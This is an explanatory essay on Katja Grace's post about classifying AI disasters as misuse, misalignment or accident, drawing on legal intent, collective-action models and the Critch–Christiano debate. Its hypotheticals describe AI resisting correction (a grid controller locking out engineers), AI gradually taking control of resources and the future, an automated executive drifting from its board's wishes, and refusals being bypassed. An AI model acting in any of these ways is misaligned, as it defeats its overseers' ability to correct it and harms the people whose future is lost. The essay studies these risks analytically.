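# Katja Grace's "Misalignment and misuse: whose values are manifest?"

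## The post and the three categories it questions

Katja Grace's *Misalignment and misuse: whose values are manifest?* (2020) is a post of fewer than 500 words about how people classify the disasters that AI might cause. Researchers and policy analysts often sort them by whether somebody used AI to do harm, the AI pursued harmful goals of its own, or something went wrong that nobody intended. Grace argues that this sorting works poorly for a kind of disaster she considers likely, in which some people and some AI systems each get what they want and the rest of the world suffers.

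Grace co-founded AI Impacts, a research project on questions relevant to AI forecasting and decisions about AI. The project is best known for its large surveys of machine-learning researchers. According to her personal site, *Katja Grace*, her subjects include technological trajectories, expert prediction and anthropic reasoning (how to reason from the fact of one's own existence), and Time magazine has listed her among the 100 most influential people in AI.

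Grace wrote the post for her blog, "world spirit sock puppet". Copies appeared on AI Impacts, on LessWrong (a discussion forum with a long-standing interest in AI risk) and on the Alignment Forum, LessWrong's sister site for technical research. The AI Impacts copy is dated 18 November 2020, but GreaterWrong (2020), an alternative interface to LessWrong, lists the LessWrong copy under 13 November, 10:10 UTC, as a link to Grace's own site. She therefore probably published the original on 13 November or shortly before. Grace thanks Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about risks from advanced AI, for a conversation that led to the post.

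### Three definitions

Grace opens with the three labels and says what she takes each to mean:

- *Misuse* means that "the bad outcomes were wanted by the people involved".
- *Misalignment* means that "the bad outcomes were wanted by AI (and not by its human creators)".
- *Accident* means that the bad outcomes "were not wanted by those in power" and yet "happened anyway due to error".

All three categories of disaster are defined by who wanted the bad outcome. Here, an AI "wants" an outcome if it steers events towards it, whether or not it has feelings. Only the definition of an accident also requires that somebody or something erred.

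Each label fits some cases easily. If a fraudster uses AI to clone a company director's voice and phones the accounts department to order a payment, that is misuse, because the fraudster wanted the theft. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) also give deepfakes of this sort (realistic but synthetic audio, images or video) as an example of misuse in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, an article for the policy site Lawfare. Their typical accident is a self-driving car misreading its surroundings and causing a collision. Nobody wanted the crash, and the car was not aiming for it.

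In a hypothetical case of misalignment, a company trains an AI to run a power grid cheaply, but training leaves the system with a goal nobody chose, which is to keep control of the grid. When engineers try to correct the system, it locks them out, an outcome that serves its goal but that its makers did not want.

These labels matter because they go with different remedies. As Zwetsloot and Dafoe describe the field, people who worry about misuse discuss reviewing research before publication and keeping powerful systems away from unethical actors. People who worry about accidents work on interpretability (understanding why a system behaves as it does) and on robustness, so that a system does not fail catastrophically in unfamiliar situations.

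The categories overlap, however, partly because Grace refers to a different set of people in each definition: "the people involved", the AI's "human creators" and "those in power". The grid lockout meets the definition of an accident as well as that of misalignment, because nobody in power wanted it and it came about through an error in training. If a saboteur at the utility learned of the flaw and switched the system on because of it, the lockout would be both misuse and misalignment, since somebody involved and the AI would have wanted it but the AI's creators would not. If nobody wanted a bad outcome and nobody erred, none of the definitions applies.

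Grace offers the definitions as a summary of how other people talk, so it would be unfair to read their wording too strictly. But because the definitions overlap, even a straightforward scenario can fall under two labels. If Grace had shown only that, she would have shown only that the definitions need tidying.

### The thesis

Grace also argues that outcomes result from "the interplay of choices, driven by different values", so it need not make sense to trace a disaster to any one party's values. She has in mind a scenario in which AI gives a group of people things they want, at the expense of future or distant resources that they do not own or do not care about. In her example, a business owner named Bob adopts a profitable AI while suspecting that such systems will eventually control everything. The loss requires both Bob's choice and the AI's aims, and Grace considers this "a natural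 way for the future to be destroyed in an economy" rather than an odd corner case. She therefore doubts that the question in her title has a single answer. She claims only that the three concepts "seem less helpful" when one thinks about specific scenarios. She proposes no new labels and still calls Bob "a misuser" and the AI "misaligned", but she drops the assumption that one such word must describe the whole event.

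### Intent alignment

Some replies to Grace depend on a narrower technical idea, *intent alignment*. An AI has intent alignment if it tries to do what its operator wants. It can still cause an accident if it misunderstands an instruction or lacks the skill to carry it out. The definition also doesn't require the AI to consider anyone other than its operator.

An aligned AI can therefore do a great deal of harm. The voice-cloning system in the fraud case may be perfectly aligned with the fraudster. In an interview with the podcaster Robert Wiblin, the philosopher Will MacAskill gives the example of a hammer, which is "just an extension of my will" and can be used on a nail or on somebody's head. MacAskill puts the hammer at one end of a range. At the other end is an AI with goals wholly its own, which helps people only if it gets paid or happens to feel like it. MacAskill is interested in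 the debate about where AI should fall between the two.

The operator need not be malicious, either. Suppose a factory owner asks an aligned AI to cut the cost of waste disposal, and the AI finds a cheap and legal site upstream from a village. The owner has nothing against the villagers but never thinks about them. The AI has done what its operator wanted, and the villagers are worse off. Aligning it better with the owner would not help them. Some researchers use "alignment" more broadly, for AI that does what people *ought* to want, and the factory's AI fails that standard.

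Misalignment in Grace's sense differs slightly from a lack of intent alignment, because she compares what the AI wants with what its *creators* want, whereas intent alignment concerns what its *operator* wants. Creators and operators are often the same people, or want the same things. But if a company's system faithfully helps a stranger commit fraud, it has intent alignment while pursuing an outcome that its creators did not want. Under a literal reading of Grace's definition, this is misalignment, though she probably did not intend that. The case shows why it helps to ask whose wishes someone has in mind when they call a system aligned.

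### What counts as an accident

In 2019 Zwetsloot and Dafoe called the division of AI risks into misuse and accident "a prevailing approach in the field". Their definitions of the two terms differ from Grace's in ways that affect her argument. They define misuse as unethical use of AI, with malice as the clearest case. A person can use AI unethically without wanting the harm that follows, so their category is broader than Grace's and might well include the careless factory owner.

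An accident, for Zwetsloot and Dafoe, is harm that arises when an AI system behaves in unintended ways. That covers the car that crashes and also the grid controller that locks out its engineers, so misalignment needs no category of its own. It does not cover a legislator who mistakenly permits a system that then works exactly as its designers intended. Grace's definition can cover that, because she requires an error without saying whose. (Zwetsloot and Dafoe themselves thought the two-way division too narrow and wanted to add a structural perspective, which looks at the incentives and surroundings that push many actors towards harm.)

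Other writers draw the lines differently. Arnold and Toner's *AI Accidents* (2021), a policy brief from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, uses "accidents" for the unpredictable failures of fragile machine-learning systems in places such as hospitals, power plants and weapons platforms. The essay *Alignment is not all you need* begins with a list close to Grace's: malfunctions, misuse and misalignment. "Malfunction" also puts the fault in the machine. David Krueger's post *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy* rejects the whole division. In a comment on the post, Rob Bensinger interpreted the division as being only about whether developers intended the result when their AI does something sufficiently bad.

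Two comments under Grace's post on LessWrong also discussed the word "accident". One commenter had understood it to mean only that the AI system's operator did not want the bad thing to happen, which would make it "a superset of misalignment". On this definition the grid lockout is both misalignment and an accident, so there is no point in asking which of the two it was. The commenter's scheme is tidier than Grace's, except in cases where the operator wanted the misaligned outcome. If the saboteur is the operator, for example, the AI and its operator wanted the outcome but its creators did not, so the case is misalignment in Grace's sense but not an accident in the commenter's.

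One step of Grace's argument fails if she adopts the new definition, under which only the operator's wishes count. She suggests that other people, such as lawmakers or the technology's developers, may have left the decision to somebody like Bob by accident. Under the new definition, their mistakes cannot make the outcome an accident. Her difficulty over Bob himself remains. He is the operator, and he goes ahead despite suspecting what is coming, but the definition does not settle whether a person in that position "didn't want" the result. The commenter still accepted Grace's broader point, agreeing that in realistic scenarios there is "usually no single root cause" on which to base this kind of classification.

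The other comment applied the test to the AI instead of the operator. On this view, an outcome is an accident if the bad part was irrelevant to the AI, which did not aim for it but caused it through its other actions. The car crash easily passes this test, but so do many of the disasters that people usually call misalignment. Researchers who worry about misaligned AI usually imagine a system that pursues some unrelated goal and uses up what people need along the way, rather than one that hates people.

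Grace's own example fits this pattern. Her AI systems want certain businesses to succeed, at least nominally, and the future is worthless because they have used all the resources for that. One could say that they wanted the bad outcome, since they wanted the resources, or that its badness was irrelevant to them. Both descriptions fit the facts of the scenario, so under the second commenter's definition, the choice between "misalignment" and "accident" depends on which description one prefers.

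This is a problem for Grace's statement that the disaster required the AI to be misaligned. The statement holds if "misaligned" means having aims that conflict with human ones, but it is much weaker if the word means wanting the bad outcome, which is how she defines it at the start. Her last paragraph suggests the first, looser meaning. It refers to "newly-minted misaligned AI values", which are bad because they would fill the universe with 21st-century businesses, and an AI could have them without wishing to harm anyone.

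This makes the thesis slightly stronger. If the AI was indifferent to the loss and Bob cared mainly about his business, then neither of them sought the loss, and explaining it requires looking at what each stood to gain from the other.

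## How one business owner's choice leads to the bad outcome

Bob, a business owner, is considering buying an AI system that works out business strategy. Grace supposes that it will make the difference between a thriving business and a struggling one, which would change his life. Bob also suspects that AI will take over in several hundred years "if this sort of thing continues". Grace thinks he would probably still buy the system without hesitating.

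Grace only outlines what follows. The systems are profitable, so many companies adopt them, and over a long period the systems gather resources and influence, until the whole universe serves businesses that succeed in name only. For example, a company's accounts might show record sales every year although no customer benefits.

Grace doesn't explain how software that advises firms comes to own everything, or why nobody stops it during those centuries, and a sceptic could reject the scenario for that reason. But her point about labels requires only a person who makes a profitable choice while suspecting that many such choices will end badly.

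As evidence that people behave like this, Grace says that businesses use petrol vehicles without much thought, even when the people involved genuinely expect climate change to be a massive catastrophe in hundreds of years. This is a good reason to think that such a belief needn't stop people, but it is much weaker evidence about why. The owner of a delivery van may care little about the distant future, or may care a great deal but think that one van makes no difference to it. Much of the disagreement about Bob depends on which of these is true of him.

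### How each label fits in part

A universe full of nominal businesses satisfies the values of the AI systems. No human wanted that. Bob wanted one business to do well, probably for a few decades. So there is a good case for calling this outcome "misalignment".

But the systems got their start because people like Bob chose them. Grace assumes for the sake of the story, with a "let's say", that they chose knowingly, and she writes that Bob liked the outcome more than "the long glorious human future where his business was less good". To her, that choice sounds like misuse.

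Grace suggests that the outcome may be an "accident" in the sense that legislators or the technology's makers left the decision to Bob by mistake. Suppose lawmakers required vendors to show that a strategy system would not defraud customers or crash the stock market, but nobody thought to ask about the next three centuries. The lawmakers made an error and did not want the outcome. Bob made no error, since he understood the product and got what he paid for.

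One commenter under the post tried to combine two of the labels by saying that Bob "used the misalignment in his favor", but was not quite happy with the wording because it suggests that Bob gamed the system, when he was really dealing with a trade-off. That doubt seems right. The saboteur who switched on the faulty grid controller did use a misalignment, because the saboteur wanted the fault. Bob wants the profits, and nothing in the story suggests that the AI is profitable *because* its goals are strange, so he tolerates the misalignment and other people are harmed by it.

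### A bargain at other people's expense

Grace claims that AI technology gives Bob a new option and also brings into the world a new party with its own values. She sums up the option as "Bob has a great business, AI gets the future". Bob prefers this to a struggling business, and it also satisfies the AI's values, but it is worse for the rest of the world.

This looks like a trade, in which each side gives up something it cares less about. It differs from most trades because the AI system comes into existence along with the technology that makes the trade possible, and because Bob gives up the future, which doesn't belong to him. Economists would call the resulting harm an *externality*, since it falls on people who had no part in the choice. Bob and the AI can therefore both gain from a deal that does far more harm than good.

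Most externalities have victims who can object. The villagers downstream from the factory's waste site, for example, can sue the owner or vote for a stricter law. People who would have lived several hundred years from now can't do either of those things or pay Bob to turn the system down, so somebody alive today has to act for them.

Grace describes the resources at stake as ones that the relevant people "do not care about or do not own". Someone who doesn't care about the future will give it up for almost any profit, while someone who cares about it but doesn't own it might want to protect it and be unable to do so alone. She concludes that Bob and the AI "chose it together", and that the bad outcome took a misuser as well as a misaligned AI. Whether Bob counts as a misuser depends first on what it means to want a bad outcome.

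### Wanting the outcome and foreseeing it

Grace's definition of misuse requires that the people involved wanted the bad outcome, and Bob doesn't obviously want it. If the vendor offered him an equally profitable system that would never take over anything, he could accept it and still get everything he wanted. The loss of the future is a *foreseen side effect* of his purchase, which he expects (or at least suspects) and accepts but does not aim at.

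Philosophers and lawyers have long argued about this distinction. In Jeremy Bentham's *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation*, a consequence is directly intentional if the prospect of producing it helped lead the person to act. It is only *obliquely* intentional if the person foresaw that it was likely, but the prospect played no part in leading them to act. Bentham's example is the death of the English king William II, whom Sir Walter Tyrrel shot while hunting. If Tyrrel aimed at a stag and had no wish to kill the king, but saw that he was as likely to hit the king as the stag and shot anyway, then he killed the king intentionally, but only obliquely.

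A commenter proposed a scale with more steps under Clarke and Whittlestone's *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum about risks that arise from people's incentives. The commenter took it from law and thought it a good way to categorise AI risks:

- *Intent* is roughly the same as misuse.
- *Oblique intent* covers a known side effect.
- *Recklessness* covers a known chance of a side effect.
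- *Negligence* covers a chance that the person should have known about.
- *Accident* covers what the person couldn't have been expected to know.

Bob ranks above negligence on this scale because he suspects what is coming, and below intent because he isn't trying to bring it about. That leaves recklessness or oblique intent, depending on how sure he is. Grace says that Bob "suspects" AI systems will control everything, which suggests recklessness, but later says that people like him chose the outcome "knowingly", which suggests oblique intent.

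Courts take this difference seriously. In *Regina v. Woollin* (1998), a man had lost his temper and thrown his three-month-old son onto a hard surface, killing him. The prosecution accepted that he had not wanted to cause serious injury. The trial judge told the jury that they could still find intent if the man had realised there was a "substantial risk" of such injury, and they convicted him of murder. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, reduced the conviction to manslaughter. Lord Steyn endorsed the rule that "a result foreseen as virtually certain is an intended result", and held that the judge's phrase had blurred the line between intention and recklessness. He was discussing murder and warned that "intent" need not mean the same thing throughout criminal law. Still, someone who merely suspects that a result will follow falls well short of this test.

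The *Model Penal Code*, a template for American criminal law, leads to a similar conclusion. Under it, a person causes a result "knowingly" if they are aware that their conduct is practically certain to cause it. They are reckless if they consciously disregard a substantial and unjustifiable risk, in a way that grossly departs from how a law-abiding person would behave in their situation. Both tests concern the effects of the person's own conduct. If Bob is one buyer among thousands, he may be sure that AI will take over and also sure that his own purchase will hardly affect that outcome. Even recklessness is then debatable, since many law-abiding people are buying the same product. The commenter's scale therefore works rather badly when many people make Bob's choice, though it works well when he is the only one.

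People would ordinarily describe his choice more harshly. *Intentional Action and Side-Effects in Ordinary Language* (Knobe, 2003) reports an experiment in which people in a Manhattan park read about a company chairman who hears that a new programme will raise profits and harm the environment. The chairman replies that he doesn't care at all about the harm and only wants to make as much profit as he can. Of those who read this version, 82% said that he harmed the environment intentionally. When the programme *helped* the environment and the chairman was just as indifferent, 77% said that he did not help it intentionally.

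Knobe had only 78 participants, but Schmidt-Petri, Labarca-Pinto and Schröder (2026) found the same effect in *Quantifying the Knobe effect*, which repeated the experiment with a random sample of 2,295 people in Germany. Among those who read about the harmful plan, 90.5% said the chairman acted intentionally, while 92.5% of those who read about the helpful plan said he did not.

This probably explains why Bob's choice "sounds like misuse". Most people will say that someone who doesn't care about a harm and takes the profit did the harm on purpose. But that judgment doesn't show that he *wanted* the harm, which is the word in Grace's definition, and Knobe cautions that ordinary usage doesn't settle what is truly intentional. The chairman is also an easier case than Bob, because he knows the harm will happen, his programme causes it, and he says he doesn't care.

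David Krueger would call Bob's choice neither misuse nor an accident. In *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, which doesn't mention Grace, he argues that almost nobody wants to destroy the world, but most people are somewhat selfish and will accept some risk of it for a large personal benefit. This describes Bob well. Krueger thinks "misuse" wrongly suggests a villain who set out to cause the disaster. He also rejects "accident", telling a commenter that "a known side-effect is not an accident".

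Grace could repair her definition by letting misuse include bad outcomes that people knowingly accept. Bob would then count as a misuser if he is sure enough of what will happen. But a baker who believes in climate change and delivers bread in a petrol van would also be misusing the van. Some people will accept that, but I suspect that for most, the word "misuse" would no longer be useful for picking out fraudsters and terrorists.

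### If everyone else will adopt it anyway

Grace describes Bob as preferring one future to another. In the strongest objection in the thread under her post, a commenter replied that Bob can't choose between them. If he buys the AI, his business succeeds and AI takes over later. If he refuses, his business fails and AI takes over anyway, because other people will use it. The commenter thought Bob might even be glad to sign a contract banning AI, provided it bound everyone else too.

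This is a *collective action problem*, in which each party does best by acting a certain way, but all would be better off if none did. Another commenter told Grace that she had found a fourth failure mode, "Moloch". Moloch is an ancient god associated with child sacrifice. On LessWrong, the name stands for competition that drives people to sacrifice something they all value, though none of them wants to.

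The economist Thomas Schelling studied a milder case. Hockey players left to themselves skated without helmets, but they almost always favoured a rule requiring them when they voted in secret, according to the Taipei Times (2005). A *Newsweek* report that opens Schelling's *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* gives their reasons for going without. Some players were vain, some feared ridicule, and many believed that a helmet would put them at a disadvantage. *Newsweek* expected helmets to spread only through a compulsory rule or through fear, after injuries like the recent one to Teddy Green of the Boston Bruins. Fear is unlikely to help Bob's generation, because the injury in his case comes centuries after the decision, so a compulsory rule is the remaining option.

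In version A, which uses invented numbers, Bob decides alone for the whole world. The AI is worth 10 to him, the long human future is worth 2, and adopting the AI is certain to destroy that future. He adopts it because 10 is more than 2, and he prefers the resulting world, as Grace says.

Version B has 1,000 firms. Each owner gains 10 by adopting and values the future at 50, and each adoption adds 0.001 to the chance of losing that future. Bob gains 10 by adopting, which lowers the future's expected value to him by 0.001 × 50 = 0.05. He comes out 9.95 ahead whatever the other owners do, so he adopts, and the others do the same. The chance of losing the future reaches 1,000 × 0.001 = 1, and each owner is left with 10 instead of the 50 each would have had if nobody had adopted.

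A and B differ both in the number of firms and in how much Bob cares, so it is worth changing one thing at a time:

| | Future worth 2 to each owner | Future worth 50 to each owner |
|---|---|---|
| Bob decides alone | Adopts, and prefers the result (10 against 2) | Refuses (10 against 50) |
| 1,000 firms decide separately | All adopt, and prefer the result (10 against 2) | All adopt, and would prefer that nobody had (10 against 50) |

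A crowd is not enough to make Bob regret the outcome. He also has to care about what the crowd destroys.

In version B, each purchase creates an externality. It gives the buyer 10 and takes 0.05 from every owner, so 49.95 of the total loss of 50 falls on the other 999. These figures leave out future generations. A ban on everyone would leave each owner 40 better off. Under a partial ban, each owner who signs gives up 10 and gains 0.05 for every firm covered, so the signatories are better off once there are more than 200 of them. But any one of them would do better still by staying outside while the rest signed, which is why the commenter's contract has to bind everybody. If part of each firm's 10 comes from taking customers from its rivals, universal adoption leaves the owners with even less, and the case for a ban is stronger.

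Real decisions can be somewhat like this. Clarke and Whittlestone mention the engineers who disabled an emergency brake in Uber's self-driving car before its fatal crash in 2018 because they worried the brake would make the car look overly cautious beside competitors' vehicles. A commenter guessed that the engineers may have told themselves that disabling it wouldn't make much difference, or that they had no choice because their livelihoods were at risk. Claiming to make little difference was a poor excuse for the engineers, who could have left the brake on, but it is true of Bob's purchase in version B.

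So Grace's statement that Bob "liked it more" holds in version A but fails in version B, where he prefers adopting the system to refusing it, given what everyone else will do, but dislikes the result. His purchase in B also shows very little about his values. In A, it shows that he values the future at less than 10, but in B it shows only that he values it at less than 10,000, because below that figure the expected loss from his own 0.001 share of the risk is smaller than his gain.

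Grace's word "suspects" causes a problem even when only one person is choosing. Suppose Bob values the future at 50 and his purchase at 10, and thinks there is a 15% chance that the purchase will destroy the future. His expected loss is 7.5, which is less than 10, so he buys. If the future is destroyed, he has 10 instead of 50, which he certainly doesn't prefer. He was reckless, in the legal sense or something close to it.

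Grace can fairly answer that she stipulated Bob's preferences, and that many people do care more about their own prosperity than about the world several centuries from now. The objecting commenter partly agrees, suspecting that most people who would refuse to sign the contract don't think an AI takeover is likely. Their incentives may have led them to deceive themselves, which the commenter considers similar in some ways to not valuing the future. But the details of Grace's story fit version B better. She writes of "people like Bob", he worries about what happens if this sort of thing continues, and a single petrol vehicle doesn't change the climate.

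Version B also weakens the claim that Bob and the AI chose the outcome together. None of the thousand owners chose the loss of the future when they made their purchases. The loss also didn't depend much on Bob, since his refusal would have lowered its probability only from 1 to 0.999. Someone who likes the old labels could call this plain misalignment, because only the AI wanted the outcome. That may well be correct by Grace's definitions, but it wouldn't explain why a thousand people paid for something that every one of them would have voted to ban.

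## Whether solving misalignment or preventing misuse would be enough

A commenter on LessWrong defended the categories as useful for deciding what to work on to prevent disasters, even ones like Bob's that may not fit neatly under either. The commenter wrote that Bob's scenario would go well if researchers solved the problem normally called "misalignment", and that it would also go well if somebody solved the problem normally called "misuse".

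One reply was that solving misalignment, in the sense of achieving intent alignment, might not be enough. Bob could still deploy his strategy system, and would be more likely to because it would be trying to help his business, so the failure could still occur. A further reply was that an aligned AI would ultimately give Bob control of all its resources, which didn't sound like a worthless future, even if every human deployed such an AI.

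### What follows from needing both

The defence of the categories follows from Grace's own premise that the outcome "needed both Bob to be a misuser and the AI to be misaligned". If a disaster needs two causes, removing either one prevents it. The commenter's conclusion is slightly stronger, because a scenario that avoids one disaster may still go badly in another way.

| | Firms adopt the AI freely | Firms hold back |
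|---|---|---|
| AI not aligned with its operators | Grace's scenario: the AI systems get the future | This disaster doesn't happen |
| AI aligned with its operators | **Disputed** | This disaster doesn't happen |

Holding back would be enough only if nearly all firms did it, since Bob's refusal alone barely changes the outcome when a thousand others are buying. Likewise, alignment would be enough only if nearly all firms' systems were aligned, because if Bob's system is aligned and his competitors' are not, theirs can still take over.

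The reply about adoption matters most when alignment is incomplete. Suppose, with invented numbers again, that only 300 of the 1,000 firms would risk buying the AI, and that each purchase adds 0.001 to the chance of losing the future. The total risk is 0.3. Researchers then halve the risk from each purchase, and the other 700 firms are reassured and buy too. The risk is now 1,000 × 0.0005 = 0.5, so the improvement has made the disaster more likely. If the researchers had removed the risk completely, the number of buyers wouldn't matter.

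Grace and the commenter are also using the categories for different purposes, so both could be right. Grace doubts that "misuse" and "misalignment" are good labels for an event like Bob's, while the commenter defends them as targets for prevention. Suppose a car with worn tyres skids on an icy road and crashes. A police officer who must record one cause will struggle to choose between the ice and the tyres, but either gritting the road or replacing the tyres might have prevented the crash.

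Targeting "misuse" is less promising than it looks, though, because the usual measures against it, such as keeping powerful systems away from unethical actors, wouldn't stop a law-abiding business owner like Bob from buying a legal product. Solving the problem normally called misuse could therefore leave Bob's choice unchanged.

### Whether aligned firms would keep people in control

The disputed cell involves two separate questions: whether people would stay in control if competing firms all used aligned AI, and whether the people in control would do anything good with the future.

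AI researcher Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) tells several stories in which humanity dies out and no single person or AI is the cause. Critch quotes Grace's post as an example of earlier thinking along these lines. Grace calls Bob's AI misaligned, but Critch describes her case as short-sighted use of AI systems that *are* aligned, which moves Bob's case into the disputed cell.

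In Critch's main story, the "Production Web", technology companies sell software that recommends profitable decisions, and managers find that it can do almost all of their work. Companies that don't automate fall behind. The automated ones trade more and more with each other, until they no longer need anyone else. Customers receive so many cheap goods that nobody can make a legal case against the companies, because antitrust law is based on harm to consumers. By the time people are sure that the companies' aims conflict with human survival, it is too late to stop the companies from using up the farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

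Critch retells the story with engineers losing their jobs before managers, and again with banks that keep up by automating themselves, but the ending stays the same. He calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning one that tends to reach the same result whoever carries out each step. A harmless example is a group walking to a restaurant, where it doesn't much matter who leads, and if one person wanders off, the rest keep going and the straggler catches up. Likewise, aligning or shutting down one company's AI may not stop the Production Web. Critch wants developers to build AI with strong preferences against human extinction, and also wants less competitive pressure. He thinks both are arguably necessary, while the commenter under Grace's post thought either would be enough.

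The alignment researcher Paul Christiano objected in the comments that Critch had described misaligned AI. He argued that an aligned firm would also automate, trade with other automated firms and invest heavily, but if its shareholders were short of food or oxygen, its AI would work to get them some. Christiano also asked why an aligned chief executive wouldn't explain to the board what was happening.

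Critch answered that the board would already have given up those conversations. In his scenario, the automated chief executive checks in regularly at first, but the meetings slow the company down, so the board tells it to act without them. It may warn that its decisions will then match the board's wishes less closely, but the board tells it to go ahead anyway. Every board wishes the others would stop delegating in this way, but none can arrange a deal.

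Critch also prefers to treat alignment as a matter of degree, because small departures can add up. If a system keeps 99.99% of its alignment at each of a million steps, it ends with almost none (0.9999 to the millionth power, or about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴). This calculation assumes that the errors compound and that nobody corrects them along the way. Much of the two men's disagreement is about those assumptions.

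Christiano disagreed, writing that an AI that keeps the board happy from day to day while drifting away from what its members really want is "a paradigm example of being misaligned". He seems right to call this misaligned. If a system knows that its decisions will kill the board, and makes them because the board once told it to hurry, it isn't trying to do what the board wants in any ordinary sense. On that reading, the Production Web belongs in the top row of the table and is not evidence that aligned AI would lead to the same result.

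But Critch's account of the boards still complicates the idea of "solving" misalignment, because researchers might invent a reliable method that slows a firm down, and competing firms might decline to use it. Aligning AI would then require some restraint among adopters, so the two fixes would be less independent than they look in the table. A commenter on the exchange suggested that much depends on how much work the check-ins take. If a small team can do one in a couple of days, the system was probably only slightly misaligned to begin with. If each one takes a large fraction of the effort of training the system, Christiano's description fits better.

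Another commenter doubted that competition would go this far if AI advisers were honest. Governments already regulate companies for reasons much less serious than extinction, the commenter argued, and aligned advisers would warn leaders that they were about to die along with everyone else. A handful of powerful countries could force a slowdown, so a bargain among them should be feasible. Critch was less confident, and put at least a 10% chance on two or more cultures gradually giving up control of their technology until humanity died out.

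A week after Critch's post, Christiano (2021) published *Another (outer) alignment failure story*, a scenario he called similar in many ways to Critch's. A commenter who compared them said that Critch described a failure of coordination while Christiano described a failure of intent alignment, and that greatly reducing either failure would make the story implausible. The defence of Grace's categories uses the same reasoning. The commenter guessed that technical researchers would do slightly more good by working on alignment, but thought the researchers' own interest in the subject mattered more.

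Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, make a broader case against relying on alignment alone. They do not cite Grace, but they quote a later version of the Production Web, and David Krueger is a co-author. They argue that economies and governments serve people fairly well partly because they depend on people. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US output, and workers have received around 60% of that output for over a century. If AI does the work, most people lose their wages and therefore their influence as customers. A government funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to listen to its citizens, as is already the case for governments with large oil revenues.

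Kulveit and colleagues say that this drift can happen while each AI "successfully follows the local specification of its goals". That is a weaker condition than intent alignment, because a system can follow its written instructions and still act against what its operator wants. Christiano would call such a system misaligned. So Kulveit and colleagues don't show that Bob would lose control of an AI that was trying to help him.

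Bob's control may not be enough for everybody else. Suppose his aligned system replaces all 40 of his employees and sends him the profits. The system has yielded its resources to Bob, as the reply under Grace's post predicted, but the employees have no claim on them. Bob may not stay rich for long either. Kulveit and colleagues mention Beren Millidge's argument that owning capital is a poor way to keep power during rapid growth, since England's landed aristocracy started the industrial revolution in a strong position but lost ground to entrepreneurs.

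Scenarios like these assume that technological progress continues uninterrupted, as *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out. An effective ban or treaty would make that assumption false by moving firms into the right-hand column of the table.

### Whether a future shaped by Bob's values would be good

The reply under Grace's post inferred that the future would not be worthless if people stayed in control. But this depends on what Bob wants, and Grace introduced him as someone who may not care about distant resources.

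Joe Carlsmith, whom Grace thanks in her post, later wrote about a more general version of this problem in *An even deeper atheism* (2024). He discusses the claim that value is *fragile*, which he associates with Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and influential writer on AI risk. On this view, if a very powerful agent pursues slightly wrong values as hard as it can, the result may be worth almost nothing. Yudkowsky's examples include a future without boredom, in which people repeat one perfect experience for ever.

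The reasoning is that two goals can agree in ordinary circumstances and diverge at the extremes. A shop with high sales is usually pleasing its customers, but a powerful agent that wants the highest possible sales figure might find that the best method involves no customers. Carlsmith cites Grace here for the point that Yudkowsky's examples are rather particular ways of being "slightly" wrong. Showing that small errors of every kind are as bad would take a further argument. Grace's misuse post makes a different point.

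Carlsmith then asks why the reasoning should apply only to AI. Some of his friends would be content with a future of endlessly repeated bliss, which Yudkowsky thinks would destroy nearly all value. Many people also want good things mainly for themselves and their families. If small differences in values are disastrous under extreme optimisation, most humans are a danger to each other, and an AI that perfectly served one of them would endanger the rest.

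Carlsmith doesn't accept this bleak conclusion. He thinks a great many people would do far better with the universe than a machine that wanted only paperclips (the standard example of a worthless goal). He also points out that people have never relied on having identical values. They live together partly because nobody has enough power to impose their values on everyone else. This supports the reply under Grace's post, which imagined every human deploying an aligned AI. In that world Bob can waste his own share, but people who care about the future can look after theirs. The support is much weaker if only a few people like Bob own the useful systems. Carlsmith also warns that many powerful agents aren't enough, since some of the power has to belong to those with good aims.

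Bob's lifespan is a further difficulty, because Grace's disaster comes several hundred years after he buys the AI, when he can no longer take control of anything. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) distinguishes *static* alignment, in which an AI's goals match someone's present goals, from *dynamic* alignment, in which they keep matching when that person's goals change. A statically aligned AI might learn that Bob wants a thriving 21st-century business and still be pursuing that goal in the 25th century. The result could look much like the universe in Grace's story, even though the AI was aligned with Bob on the day he bought it. A dynamically aligned AI could instead follow Bob's changing wishes, and perhaps those of the people who inherit it.

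So a future in the disputed cell could have value, but intent alignment alone doesn't guarantee that it will. Much depends on whom the systems serve and whether those people can change their minds.

### When aligning AI makes misuse easier

As Grace describes Bob's case, misalignment and misuse have to occur together. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung consider a situation in which either could cause a catastrophe alone, and work on one may worsen the other. They write about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as hypothetical AI that outperforms humans at virtually every intellectual task, and don't discuss Bob.

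A misaligned AGI might try to take over, because power and resources are useful for almost any goal. A would-be dictator could instead use an aligned AGI to take over. Unlike Bob, who is merely willing to accept a bad side effect, the dictator needs an AI that reliably follows instructions, because one that kept pursuing its own goals would be a poor tool for carrying out a long plan.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung deny that this makes the tradeoff inevitable. Whether an aligned AI neglects anybody's interests depends on whose goals it shares. If it serves everyone whose interests matter morally, it has no excluded group to harm. Partial alignment might also be enough to prevent a takeover without making the system easy to use as a weapon. Developers could also give AI limited goals, such as "have fun tonight" rather than "maximise pleasure", which would give it less reason to gather unlimited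 power.

They are more pessimistic about the methods that developers actually use:

| Method | How it works | Assessment of misuse risk by Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung |
|---|---|---|
| Representation engineering | Developers alter a model's internal activity to make it, for example, more honest or less inclined to seek power | People with access to the model's internals can push it the other way |
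| Reinforcement learning from human feedback | Human ratings of a model's answers guide further training | It makes the model more useful to bad users as well, and anyone able to retrain the model can give it different aims |
| Constitutional AI | A language model supplies the feedback instead of people | It makes harmful systems easier to train, as its developers acknowledged |
| Robustness research | Researchers try to keep behaviour stable when inputs are unfamiliar or hostile | There may be no direct route to misuse, and success could block manipulative prompts |

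Developers also train models to refuse harmful requests, which should offset some of the danger. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reply that users keep finding ways around the refusals, and that a little further training can remove them. The worst case is an AI that obediently carries out complicated plans but doesn't reliably refuse malicious ones.

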